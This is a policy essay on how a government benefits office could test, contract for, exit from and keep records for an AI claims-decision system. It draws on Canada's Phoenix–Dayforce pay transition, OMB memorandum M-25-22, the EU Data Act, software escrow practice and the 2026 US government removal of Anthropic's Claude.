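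Before that, officials are comparing gross and net pay in the two systems, employee by employee, for the same pay periods, a check that Queensland abandoned. The first cycle began in November 2025, and a second, with more employees, was scheduled for April to June 2026, according to the Government of Canada's quarterly progress report, *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025).

Phoenix is a doubtful standard for judging Dayforce, though. According to PIPSC, 32 per cent of federal employees reported pay errors in 2023–24. When the two systems disagree, Dayforce may be right, and when they agree, both may be using the same wrong data. Phoenix also had a backlog of more than 233,000 pay transactions in September 2025, and the auditors warned that the errors could carry over into Dayforce. The benefits office would have the same problem if it tested an AI system against caseworkers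 who were using faulty records.

The timing of the first cycle also limits what officials can conclude from it. According to the Government of Canada, the build was 51 per cent complete at the end of December 2025, so the early comparisons were useful for finding faults but could not show that the finished system would work correctly. Queensland's experience suggests comparing individual pay again after engineers stop making changes.

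### Delay and easy cases

In January 2026, Public Services and Procurement Canada cut about three years from the Dayforce schedule, partly to avoid the cost and complexity of running two systems for so long. Karen Hogan, the Auditor General, told a parliamentary committee that the change leaves significantly less time to fix existing problems and prepare departments (*Opening Statement of Karen Hogan, Auditor General of Canada*). The government made this cut even after paying for the Phoenix launch, so the pressure to stop paying for two systems must be strong.

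The benefits office would also have good reason to move quickly once it has the evidence. The comparisons cost little, but the office must keep 450 caseworkers whom it would otherwise have let go, which adds 37.5 caseworker-years of pay for every month of the rollout. Delay can also hurt claimants. If the AI system made errors in 2 per cent of claims and the staff in 5 per cent, each month before it took over would mean about 2,500 avoidable wrong decisions. The office could move on as soon as it has decided enough claims and the appeals have come back, rather than wait for a fixed date.

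Pilots can also be cheap and quick but show very little, because the first cases are often the easy ones. Universal Credit began with single people without children, and Gartner advised starting Phoenix where pay was simplest. Starting with easy cases is a sensible way to limit harm, but it makes the results hard to apply to everyone else. Relying on volunteers creates a similar problem, since people who agree to let an AI system decide their claim probably have simpler affairs or more confidence with computers than those who decline. OMB's opt-in rule for pilots encourages such samples.

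The effect can reverse the result. Suppose 80 per cent of claims are simple and 20 per cent are complex:

| | Simple claims | Complex claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff errors | 4.5% | 7% | 5% |
| AI system errors | 3% | 28% | 8% |

A pilot limited to simple claims would show the AI system outperforming the staff, but an office that relied on this result to extend the system to all claimants would make 30,000 more mistakes a year.

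The office could avoid this by letting the AI system decide simple claims for real while still running it silently on complex ones. The comparison would then cover the whole caseload without putting the claimants with the most complicated lives at risk first. If the system never meets the required standard on complex claims, staff can keep deciding them. There are 200,000 complex claims a year, which would occupy 100 caseworkers at 45 minutes per claim, and probably more because complex claims take longer.

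## Contract terms for leaving a supplier

The benefits office will eventually stop using its AI system. The supplier may raise its price, go bankrupt or lose the next tender, or supervisors may find too many mistakes despite careful testing. The exit clause determines what the supplier must do then. The office should negotiate that clause before it signs, while several companies still want the work, because it will have little bargaining power once 450 caseworkers have left.

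### What an exit clause contains

An exit clause first sets the notice period, which is how far in advance one side must tell the other that it is ending the contract. The office wants to give short notice and receive long notice, because it needs more time to find a new system than the supplier needs to find a new customer.

The clause should also require the supplier to keep the system running for a set period after the contract ends. Suppose the office needs 220 days to choose, install and test a replacement, which is how long the Pentagon took to drop one supplier's model in 2026. If the contract guarantees only 90 days of continued service, the office has no AI system for the remaining 130 days. In that time, about 356,000 claims arrive and the 50 remaining caseworkers decide 36,000, leaving 320,000 waiting. The office could avoid that queue by estimating how long a replacement would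 take and having the contract guarantee service for that long. Continued service does not help, though, if the office is leaving because the system makes unlawful decisions.

Over several years the supplier's engineers learn things that nobody writes down, such as why claims from self-employed people go through an extra check. A knowledge-transfer term requires the supplier to document this knowledge and explain it to whoever takes over. A data-return term requires the supplier to hand over the case data in an agreed format and then delete its own copies. The software or the model is harder to obtain, and customers sometimes secure access by having the supplier deposit copies with a third party.

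Price caps matter most during the exit, when the office can't do without the supplier. The system does the work of 450 caseworkers, so the supplier could raise its price almost to their payroll cost before rehiring them became cheaper. Even then, rehiring would take months. A cap should cover both the continued service and the hourly rates of the supplier's engineers who help with the move.

An exit plan sets out who does what, in what order and by when. A plan written at signing goes out of date once the office changes its forms or the supplier changes its model, so the contract should require an update at least once a year.

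The same terms have to do different work in a handback:

| Term | In a supplier switch | In a handback |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Time to choose and test another system | Time to hire and train caseworkers |
| Continued service | The old system decides claims until the new one is ready | The old system decides fewer claims as caseworkers start |
| Knowledge transfer | Engineers explain the set-up to other engineers | Engineers explain to caseworkers how the system decides |
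| Data return | Files that another system can read | Case files that a person can read |
| Exit plan | Dates for moving software | Dates for moving work to staff |

A supplier can do most of what a switch requires, but it can't provide caseworkers, and its employees may never have decided a claim by hand. It also has little reason to try hard for a customer it has just lost, so the office could hold back part of the final payment until the replacement works. None of these terms offers much protection if the supplier is bankrupt.

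### What American agencies put in their contracts

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), OMB memorandum M-25-22, sets out how federal agencies should buy AI. It is the companion to the memorandum on using AI. It covers contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and older contracts once an agency renews or extends them.

Agencies must include terms that address vendor lock-in, where changing suppliers costs too much to be realistic, but the memorandum lets them choose the protections. Its examples are knowledge transfer, portable data and models, rights to code and models produced under the contract, and transparent licensing and pricing. Agencies must also have a process to ensure that the components they need to run and monitor a system remain available for as long as necessary. The memorandum sets no minimum period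 of continued service and no cap on prices, so an agency could comply with a fairly weak exit clause.

OMB only encourages agencies to require a rollback, in which the supplier returns to an earlier version of the system if a new one falls below the agreed standard. The term deserves more weight, because suppliers change their models often and a rollback is much quicker than a switch or a handback. It works only if the supplier keeps the old version long enough. Even at full volume, the benefits office would take 86 days to decide the roughly 235,000 claims it needs to detect a doubling of severe errors. The office should also allow time for claimants to appeal, so a rollback term is of little use to it if the supplier deletes the old version after a month.

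Vought also advises agencies to decide in advance, "where practicable", when they would stop using a system. Rising costs, changed needs, new demands from the supplier or worse performance could prompt a review. For the benefits office, a useful criterion would set a threshold, such as a 50% rise in successful appeals in a quarter, and name the official who must act on it. An agency that sets no criteria can keep a mediocre system for years because no one has to decide whether to keep it. Such criteria are still weaker than an authority that lapses by law unless someone renews it.

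Under the closeout rules, an agency that decides not to extend a contract should immediately agree with the supplier on the format of the data, when its access will expire and how to transfer what it is owed. By then the supplier knows it is losing the customer, so an agency would do better to settle these arrangements in the first year and then check that they still work.

Like OMB's memorandum on using AI, M-25-22 excludes national security systems and the intelligence agencies. It also doesn't cover ordinary commercial software with AI built in, such as a word processor, or AI that a contractor happens to use in its own work.

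An older continuity-of-services clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, fills one of the gaps. Contracting officers may add the clause, FAR 52.237-3, when a service is vital and they expect a difficult transition. At the agency's request, the contractor must keep providing services for up to 90 days after the contract expires, agree on a transition plan with its successor and keep enough experienced staff on the job. The agency pays reasonable costs plus a limited fee, which roughly caps the price.

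In principle, the clause covers handing the work to another contractor or back to the government. But it assumes that the contractor's employees do the work and can train their successors. That suits a company that guards buildings or maintains aircraft, whereas an AI supplier could spend 90 days training the benefits office's staff and still leave them unable to decide a complicated claim.

### British and European terms

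The British government's Model Services Contract, a template for large and complex service contracts, includes a schedule on exit. The supplier drafts an exit plan soon after the contract starts and keeps it up to date. It also maintains registers of the assets it uses to provide the service. If the authority asks, the supplier must help move the work to a new supplier or back in-house. The exit plan is better timed than the American closeout rules, because the supplier writes it while it still hopes for a renewal.

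A department can bring a service "in-house" without returning any decisions to caseworkers, for example by running the same AI system on its own servers. If the benefits office wants a plan for handing decisions back to caseworkers, it has to ask for one explicitly and write most of it itself, because the supplier doesn't know how many caseworkers the office could hire.

European Union law makes some exit terms compulsory. The Data Act, a 2023 law that has applied since September 2025, lets customers of cloud and similar data-processing services move to another provider or to their own computers. A contract may not require more than two months' notice of a move. The provider then has 30 days to complete it, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible, and must keep the service running in the meantime. The customer may extend the transition once, for as long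 as it considers appropriate, so a benefits office that needed 220 days could have them. After the transition, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. From January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching.

An AI system that a supplier runs in the cloud would probably count as such a service, but the Data Act has gaps. Its ban on switching charges does not cover services built mainly for one customer, and a benefits system could well be built that way. Providers may also withhold their trade secrets, so the office would get back its claims and the decisions on them but not the model. The customer's right to leave also doesn't help much if the provider ends the service first.

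### Removing Claude from American agencies

On 27 February 2026 President Trump banned the US government from using products made by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated the company a supply chain risk and gave the Pentagon six months to phase out its products.

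Some agencies cut off access within hours, while others waited for guidance. The State Department moved to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model then almost a year old. An agency whose staff use a chatbot to draft and summarise can probably change models in an afternoon, even if the new one is somewhat worse.

The Pentagon had a harder task. In March its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The United States and Israel had attacked Iran the day after Hegseth set the deadline, so the department could hardly go without the service during a switch.

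The move was not complete by the original deadline in late August. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 per cent of it was done and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, 220 days after the order and more than five weeks after the deadline, the department confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

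Accounts of the final weeks differ. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, cited people familiar with the matter who said the department was still using Claude the week before, in intelligence work and in operations against Iran. They also said Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which Palantir operates. Michael had said all the Maven work moved months earlier. Both accounts could be right if the last uses were outside Maven, but Michael had an interest in describing a smooth transition, and most of the BBC's sources were anonymous.

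Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed "these things are not just plug and play". She said Claude would have been difficult to remove quickly because Palantir had built it deeply into Maven. In such an arrangement, a department may have good exit terms with the company that runs its platform but none with the company whose model the platform depends on. The benefits office should therefore require its main supplier to secure matching terms from its own suppliers.

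A lack of continued service is unlikely to explain the delay. According to one of the BBC's sources, Pentagon employees used Claude throughout the dispute, so the department had more than twice the 90 days of continued service that FAR 52.237-3 allows. It also had willing replacements in OpenAI, Google and xAI, which had agreed to lawful use without Anthropic's restrictions, although Michigan Public reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's red lines. M-25-22 would probably not have helped either, because its exclusion for national security systems almost certainly covers the classified part of the work.

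Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that the department now wants several. Having several would make the next switch easier. He also said that users of Maven preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, though he offered no measurements.

This supplier switch moved the work from one company's model to others', and nobody had to show that analysts could sort the satellite images and drone footage without a model. The 220 days are therefore a poor guide to how long it would take to return the work to staff. That might take much longer where the staff have gone, as in the benefits office, and less time where analysts have stayed in their jobs and kept their skills, as many at the Pentagon may have done.

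### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the Pentagon's directive, so agencies and contractors could keep using Claude while the case went on, as ABP Live's *Claude-Maker Anthropic Suspends Mythos 5, Fable 5 Access for Foreign Nationals* reported in June. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company and found the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

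On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which applied in the Washington case, covers the same kind of risk from any person. The appeals court held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. It also found that the Pentagon had skipped mandatory steps before excluding the company, but treated this as a harmless error.

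As a result, according to MeriTalk, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and defence contracts, while the California ruling against the wider restrictions stands. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

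An agency that removed Claude in February may thus have obeyed an order that a court later found unlawful, and then had to decide whether to resume using Claude. Many agencies evidently used it. Anthropic says weekly users of its government product have increased about eightfold since February, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. That figure covers state and local governments as well as federal agencies.

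Until the end of October, agencies could have Claude for one dollar per user under a promotional deal. Under the deal that replaced it, they pay for what they use at a 40 per cent discount with no minimum purchase, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Having no minimum makes leaving easier, and M-25-22 suggests favouring suppliers that don't require one. But the discount doesn't cap the price, so the bill still rises if the list price goes up. MeriTalk adds that the purchasing agency gave no end date for the discount. If the benefits office signed up at one dollar and then let its caseworkers go, it would have almost no alternative to accepting the new price.

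### When the supplier withdraws the model

A supplier may also stop providing a model, for instance because it is retiring an old version or because a government orders it to. Exit clauses can deal fairly well with retirement by requiring notice and a period of continued service, but they are much less useful against a government order.

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government issued an export-control directive telling the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company therefore had to disable both models for every customer. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the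 directive did not itself order a general shutdown. Anthropic presumably could not separate foreign nationals from other users quickly enough.

The government apparently believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complied, but argued that the method had exposed only a few minor faults that were already known.

Mythos 5 was intended for vetted government cyber defenders and research partners, according to an Estonian report (am.ee, *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, 2026). Parts of the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, lost access to it after the White House imposed limits, DiMolfetta reported on 24 June (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). This may have had more to do with the dispute over supply chain risk than with the export directive. When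 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, the first users were more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies (Moon, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (CBS News, *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*).

The suspension lasted 18 days. Few public services can have depended on Fable 5, because it had been available for only three days before the suspension. If the benefits office had depended on it and had no substitute, about 44,000 claims would have been waiting by the time the suspension ended. A notice period would not have prevented this backlog, because contracts commonly excuse suppliers from doing what the law forbids, and Anthropic itself had almost no notice.

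Anthropic's other models kept working, and in its own products new sessions ran on the customer's default model or on an older one, Claude Opus 4.8. This automatic switch is convenient for someone drafting a letter, but in the benefits office it would mean that an untested system was deciding people's claims. Where organisations had built Fable 5 into their own software, requests to it failed until their engineers chose another model.

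The office can prepare by testing a standby model and requiring the supplier to ask before substituting any other model. Silent running on 700 claims would now take about 570 hours of staff time, because caseworkers no longer decide those claims as part of their normal work. That is well under half of one caseworker's year, but the office would have to repeat the test whenever the standby model or the benefit rules changed substantially.

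The choice of standby depends on which failure the office fears. Another model from the same supplier would help if one product were withdrawn, as in June, but not if an order applied to everything the company makes, as in February. A second American supplier would help in that case. A benefits office in Europe also has to consider that the US government might restrict several American suppliers at once. After the June suspension, which also affected British customers, Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI and online safety, raised the question of technological sovereignty. A government worried about this would want at least one standby model that it can run on its own computers.

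## Escrow and portability of software, data and models

Because exit terms offer little protection against a supplier's bankruptcy, customers often use escrow as well. The supplier deposits a copy of its software with a third party, who releases it to the customer if certain events occur. Several American states require escrow for voting machines. ICANN, which oversees internet domain names, also keeps operators on standby to run a failed company's service.

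### How escrow works

An escrow agreement has three parties: the customer, the supplier and an independent agent who holds the deposit, as Escode, which sells the service, explains in *What is Source Code Escrow?* (2024). The deposit is mainly source code, the text that programmers write and edit. Customers usually receive only a compiled version, which they can run but can't repair. The agreement sets how often the supplier must deposit a new copy. If the latest deposit were two years old, the benefits office could rebuild only a system that applies the benefit rules of two years ago.

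The agreement also lists the release events. The standard contract of NCC Group, a British escrow company, had four, according to Out-Law News (2010): the supplier becomes insolvent, chooses to stop trading, fails to maintain the software, or sells the rights to a company that doesn't take over the escrow agreement in time. Customers can negotiate others, such as the supplier dropping the product or losing its lead engineer, according to a lawyer interviewed in *IDG research*, published by Iron Mountain, then a rival escrow company. Neither source lists a steep price rise or a government order that forbids the supplier to provide the service.

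When a customer requests a release, the agent asks the supplier whether it objects. If the supplier doesn't reply, the agent hands over the deposit. If it objects, the agent generally waits until the two sides agree or a judge or arbitrator decides. The agent doesn't investigate who is right. Escode's *7 Myths about Software Escrow Debunked* (2021) reports that disputes over 0.688 per cent of releases went to arbitration over two decades. But a supplier that is still trading and is accused of poor maintenance has much more reason to object than a bankrupt one. The benefits office could ask for a ruling within ten days, but about 25,000 claims would be waiting by then.

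The deposit may also be unusable. Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services FAQ* describes four levels of testing. At the lowest level, the agent checks the files against a list and looks for build instructions. The agent can also compile the source code, compare the result with the program the customer runs or, at the highest level, run the rebuilt program to see whether it works.

Iron Mountain found that over 76 per cent of the deposits it analysed were incomplete. It found no build instructions in 38 per cent of them and needed more help from the developer to compile 92 per cent. That help may not be available after a bankruptcy. The figures are undated and come from a company that sells the tests, and customers may be more likely to order a test when they already have doubts. Even if the true share of incomplete deposits were half as high, it would be more than a third.

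Escrow deposits are rarely released. NCC's operational director for escrow said in 2008 that the company released no more than about 50 deposits a year out of 8,000 agreements, or roughly 0.6 per cent. Releases rose by 150 per cent in the recession year of 2009, which would bring them to about 125. At the 2008 rate, an office with a ten-year contract would have about a 6 per cent chance of needing its deposit.

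In *Source Code Escrow*, Mezrich (2001) gave this rarity as one reason to doubt that customers need escrow. The argument seems weak for a system that decides a million claims a year, since people often insure against unlikely disasters. Even an unopened deposit can be useful, because a customer can threaten to request its release if the supplier neglects maintenance. But Mezrich's doubt is harder to answer if nobody has tested the deposit.

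### Voting machines and weapons

American states require voting-machine makers to place source code in escrow, but for different purposes. Michigan Election Law's *Computer program; disposition and use of source code* lets state officials use the code only to analyse and test the software. The California Secretary of State's regulations, *Escrow of Source Codes*, are also meant to let a county keep using and maintaining a system if the vendor fails to maintain it. The benefits office's agreement would need to allow continued use and maintenance, because a right to inspect the code wouldn't let the office run it.

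California's regulations require escrowed material to be stored at 35 to 45 per cent humidity and 60 to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, but they don't require the escrow company to verify what is in the container. The Secretary of State may audit a deposit for cause. A vendor can also block access by swearing that the condition for access has not occurred.

The California Elections Code closes part of the gap. An exact copy of the approved code must go straight from the agency that tested the system to the escrow facility within ten business days of approval, so the vendor cannot deposit something else by mistake or on purpose. The benefits office could do the same by having whoever runs its acceptance tests make the deposit.

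North Carolina relies more on penalties. *Voting systems*, a state law, requires vendors to deposit the code, build scripts, full documentation and a list of the programmers who wrote the software. The vendor's chief executive must swear that the deposit matches the system in use and ensure that it continues to match. Willful violation is a felony, and the elections board can also impose a penalty of up to $100,000 per violation.

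The state lost a supplier over this law in 2005. Diebold, a voting-machine maker, asked a court for an exemption, arguing that it couldn't deposit all the code because it relied so heavily on other companies' software. The judge dismissed the case. The elections board certified Diebold three days later anyway, but the company withdrew because it could not meet the escrow deadline, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that fought Diebold and the board in court. EFF reported that a competitor, ES&S, said it would comply. So a government can insist on escrow if at least one capable bidder accepts it, though it may be left with little choice of supplier.

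An AI supplier could make a stronger version of Diebold's argument. A company that builds a benefits system around another developer's closed model can deposit its own code, but it has no copy of the model to deposit.

The Pentagon has a cheaper approach, leaving technical data with the contractor and ordering it when needed. *Deferred Delivery of Technical Data or Computer Software* (1988), a clause in its purchasing rulebook, DFARS, lets it demand items that the contract marked for later delivery, for up to two years after the contractor finishes or the contract ends. Under a related DFARS clause on deferred ordering, the contracting officer can order any data generated under the contract for up to three years, paying only for conversion, copying and delivery.

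No third party holds a copy under these clauses, so they offer little protection if the contractor disappears. Officials also have to know what to ask for. *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that weapons programmes don't always plan properly for the data rights they need. None of the five programmes it examined fully met the Defense Department's policy, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Struggles to Manage Weapon System IP*. Staff at all the selected programmes said that checking everything contractors delivered took a lot of time and resources, according to The Maritime Executive's *Vendor Lock-In and Lack of Data Rights Are Delaying Navy Maintenance*. The benefits office has far fewer specialists than the Pentagon, so it would do better to ask for a short list of items and test them all.

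### Domain registries and their standby operators

A registry is a company that runs an internet ending such as .wed and keeps the record of who holds each name under it. If a registry fails, websites and email addresses can stop working. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names, therefore requires registries to deposit their data with an escrow agent every day. Under the timetable in *Data Escrow* (2025), a compliance statement among the documents for ICANN's new domain programme, the agent receives a full copy each Sunday and either a full copy or a file of changes on the other days. A clause that appears in 1,093 contracts, according to Law Insider's *Verification of Deposits*, requires the agent to check the format and completeness of each deposit within 24 hours and notify ICANN.

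Daily checks reveal an incomplete deposit within a day or so, rather than after a bankruptcy. The registries have an easier task than a software company because they deposit records in a standard format that a computer can check.

ICANN also has three standby operators ready to use the data. They are the Canadian and Chinese registries and Nominet, which runs .uk, according to ICANN's *Emergency Back-end Registry Operator*. They hold five-year contracts to step in if a registry fails, according to ICANN's *FAQ About Emergency Back-end Registry Operators (EBERO)*. A standby operator takes over five critical functions, such as directing visitors to the right website, but none of the extra services that the registry sold. Registries must provide a financial bond to pay for this if they go out of business, according to *Four more gTLDs in emergency measures* from Domain Incite, a domain industry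 news site.

ICANN used the scheme for .wed in 2017, .desi in 2023 and .nowruz in 2024, and then for four endings that had no customers. Nominet took over each time. But .wed had 39 names, .desi 1,743 and .nowruz about a dozen, so these cases don't show whether a standby operator could take over a large registry. Nominet described the .nowruz takeover as the first to preserve the digital signatures that computers use to check that an address is genuine, which suggests that the earlier takeovers did not go entirely smoothly.

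The .wed case also shows that a release event can be too narrow. The company behind .wed was failing as a business, but it takes a technical failure to trigger the emergency scheme. Several people with knowledge of the case told Domain Incite that someone had deliberately switched off the public directory of name holders, the least harmful function to lose, to set off the takeover. ICANN knew about it. The benefits office should let the two sides agree on a release before anything breaks, so that nobody has to cause a failure on purpose.

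Emergency operation can also last a long time. ICANN's *Next Steps for the .WED Generic Top-Level Domain* (2021) reports that ICANN ended the .wed contract in 2020 and began looking for a successor. Domain Incite wrote that nothing had come of the plan to auction .wed by July 2024.

Nominet can run another company's registry because all registries perform the same five functions. Similarly, a second AI supplier could stand by for the benefits office if it had the case data and had already tested its own system on them. If the work were handed back to people, the standby would have to be another office whose caseworkers apply the same rules and have time to spare. A bond could also pay for this help, but 250 caseworkers for six months would cost 125 caseworker-years of salary.

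### What an AI deposit needs

An AI system contains ordinary software, which an escrow agent can handle in the usual way, along with several things that older agreements may not mention:

| Item | What it is | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The numbers that the model learned in training | There is no model to run |
| Serving software | The programs that load the parameters and pass claims to the model | The parameters sit unused |
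| Instructions | The standing text that the model receives with every claim | The same model may decide claims differently |
| Reference documents | The benefit rules, rates and guidance that the system looks up | The system may apply old rules or guess |
| Test sets | Past claims with confirmed answers | Nobody can tell whether the rebuilt system is accurate |
| Hardware | A specification of the chips, and a right to buy or rent them | The office waits for chips while claims pile up |

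A model the size of Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), with 1.05 trillion parameters, takes up about 1.05 terabytes at one byte per parameter. It fits on an ordinary hard drive, and copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes less than two and a half hours. Running the model is harder than storing it. If each AI chip has 100 gigabytes free for parameters, the office needs at least 11 chips, plus memory for the claims. An escrow agent can store the specification but usually not the chips, so the office has to arrange access to them in advance.

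The office also has to adapt the tests. A rebuilt AI system may give slightly different answers on different chips, so a file-by-file comparison isn't enough to establish whether it works properly. The office can instead run the live and rebuilt systems on the same claims. If they agree on 3,000 consecutive claims, the true rate of disagreement is probably below 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 claims a year. Test sets based on real claims contain personal data, so the office would have to anonymise them or the agent would have to protect them.

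Many AI systems run in the supplier's cloud account, so a copy of the code is not enough. Escode's *Software Escrow Testing & Verification* includes a service that rebuilds the whole cloud environment elsewhere. The benefits office could buy something similar, but only for the parts of the system the supplier can deposit.

### Closed models

No developer of a leading closed model appears to have agreed publicly to put its parameters in escrow for a government customer. Developers are understandably reluctant, because the parameters are among their most valuable assets and each extra copy gives thieves another target. A thief could also run a stolen model without the developer's safeguards.

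A developer might be more willing to deposit an old version that it plans to retire, since competitors would gain less from it. An old version could suit the benefits office because it is the one the office tested. The office could make such a deposit a condition of the tender, as North Carolina did, and see whether anyone bids.

Escrow would not cover every case, even if the developer agreed to it. The February ban on Anthropic's products would also have applied to a copy of Claude held in escrow. In June, the export directive would probably have stopped an escrow agent from releasing Fable 5 to a British office. Escrow works best when a supplier fails or loses interest, but governments may have more to fear from orders and disputes.

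### Open-weight models as a fallback

The office needs neither an escrow agent nor a release event for an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer publishes, because it can download, test and keep a copy now. Mezrich had already cited the move to open-source software as a reason customers might not need escrow, and that reason is stronger where developers of closed models won't deposit them.

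The loss of quality from switching to an open model may be modest. Edwards and Emberson (2026) report that the best open models lag the best closed models by four months. If the benefits office chose the best closed model a year ago and the gap has held, an open model of about the same general ability has existed for roughly eight months. But general ability is only a rough guide to how well a model decides benefit claims. The office would still have to adapt its instructions to the new model and test it on a sample of claims without acting on its decisions.

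The office also needs chips and engineers who can run the model, and it has no supplier to call when something breaks. It should check the licence, which may restrict some uses even though the parameters are published. American agencies have a narrower choice of models, because OMB policy is to maximise the use of AI developed and produced in the United States. A developer could stop publishing new models, but it can't take back a copy the office already has.

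The office could keep the open model as a cold standby, stored and tested but not running. If it had reserved chips, it would pay for them during tests and in an emergency. This seems a better use of money than an escrow agreement that leaves out a closed model's parameters. Escrow would still make sense for the supplier's own code, such as the software that passes claims to the model and sends decisions to the payment system.

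### Data exports and shared code

Whichever model takes over, it needs the claims, and so do caseworkers. Suppliers sometimes hand over a database dump, a copy of all the tables with no explanation. A usable export also needs:

- a format that common software can read, with a written explanation of every field and code
- identifiers that link each claim to the person, the payments and any appeal
- the status of every unfinished claim, with its deadlines
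- the dates and authors of changes to a record
- letters, forms and evidence as readable files, with an index
- totals that let the recipient check whether anything is missing

A caseworker would also need the reasons for each decision. An export is not enough if the data were already wrong, as Denmark found when caseworkers had to check debts by hand.

The benefits office could adopt ICANN's routine of daily deposits and automatic checks. If the supplier exported the data only once a month and then collapsed, the office could lose the records of up to 82,000 new claims. With a daily export, it would lose about 2,700 at most. Someone should occasionally load an export into a separate database and ask a caseworker to find ten claims, because a file can pass every automatic check and still be too confusing to use.

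American federal agencies may also be able to get copies from one another, because OMB requires them to share custom-developed AI code across the government, including models and parameters, whether they wrote it or bought it. They must also publish the code as open source where practicable. If the benefits office were a federal agency and its supplier failed, another agency might already hold a working copy.

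The duty covers only custom-developed code for applications in active use, so a supplier's general-purpose model would probably fall outside it. Agencies are also exempt if sharing would break the law or a contract, endanger security, privacy or public safety, or put their own operations at risk. An agency can therefore avoid the duty by signing a restrictive contract. Sharing code was meant to save money, and OMB does not require an agency that receives a copy to maintain it or be able to run it.

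### Software without staff

Even a complete deposit needs people who understand it. Escode reports that more than half of the companies it spoke to about recent releases hired former programmers from the failed supplier. It doesn't say how many companies it spoke to, so the share is only a rough indication. If a supplier fails, North Carolina's list of programmers could be as useful as the code, provided some of them are still available.

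If the benefits office's supplier goes bankrupt and the office takes 30 days to rebuild the system from a tested deposit, the rebuilt system could then work through the backlog of claims, as it could after any pause for repairs. Escrow works as intended in this case, and the office does not need to rehire anyone to decide claims.

If a court stops the system because its decisions are unlawful, the copy in escrow will have the same fault. The case data and payment software would still be useful, but the office would have to find the caseworkers it lacks, because the programmers it hired from the supplier would not know how to decide a claim.

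## Records and reasons that let people resume a case

The benefits office receives about 2,740 claims each day. If its AI system takes ten days on an average claim, mostly waiting for documents, about 27,400 claims will be unfinished on the day the office stops the system. The claimants have already sent payslips and answered questions, and some have been promised extra time. How much of this work caseworkers can keep depends on the records.

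### A full record and a bare one

American food-aid offices already write case notes for colleagues who have never met the claimant. Connecticut tells caseworkers to explain what they did and why, including where each fact came from, what evidence confirmed it and how they calculated monthly income. The Massachusetts Department of Transitional Assistance's rules in the *Code of Massachusetts Regulations* also require caseworkers who doubt a piece of information to record why.

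Suppose the benefits office pays a monthly benefit to people with a countable income of up to $1,250 and savings of up to $6,000. The office stops its AI system on 16 June, and the next morning a caseworker opens the claim of an invented claimant, Ms R.:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Ms R., one child. Applied 4 June. Decision due 4 July |
| Rules | Version in force since 1 April. The higher income limit from 1 July covers only new claims |
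| Earnings | March $1,640, April $1,180, May $1,210. Source: payslips, which match the tax register |
| Countable income | $1,200 a month, leaving out $430 of back pay in March. Reason: rule 14 excludes one-off pay for earlier work, and the employer's letter says the $430 was for November |
| Savings | $2,150. Source: bank statement of 31 May |
| Missing document | Statement for a second account. Reason: the first statement shows $50 a month going to an account that Ms R. did not list |
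| Promise to claimant | She may send the statement by 27 June instead of 20 June (chat, 12 June). Reason: her bank is slow, and rule 31 allows extra time if the delay is not the claimant's fault |
| Decision so far | Ms R. passes the income test. The savings test is open |
| Next step | Grant the claim if total savings are $6,000 or less. Phone her before refusing for a missing statement |
| System | Versions of the model and its instructions, with a link to the log |

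The caseworker can finish this claim within minutes of receiving the bank statement. Without the three reasons, every fact and date in the record is still correct, but the caseworker has much more to do:

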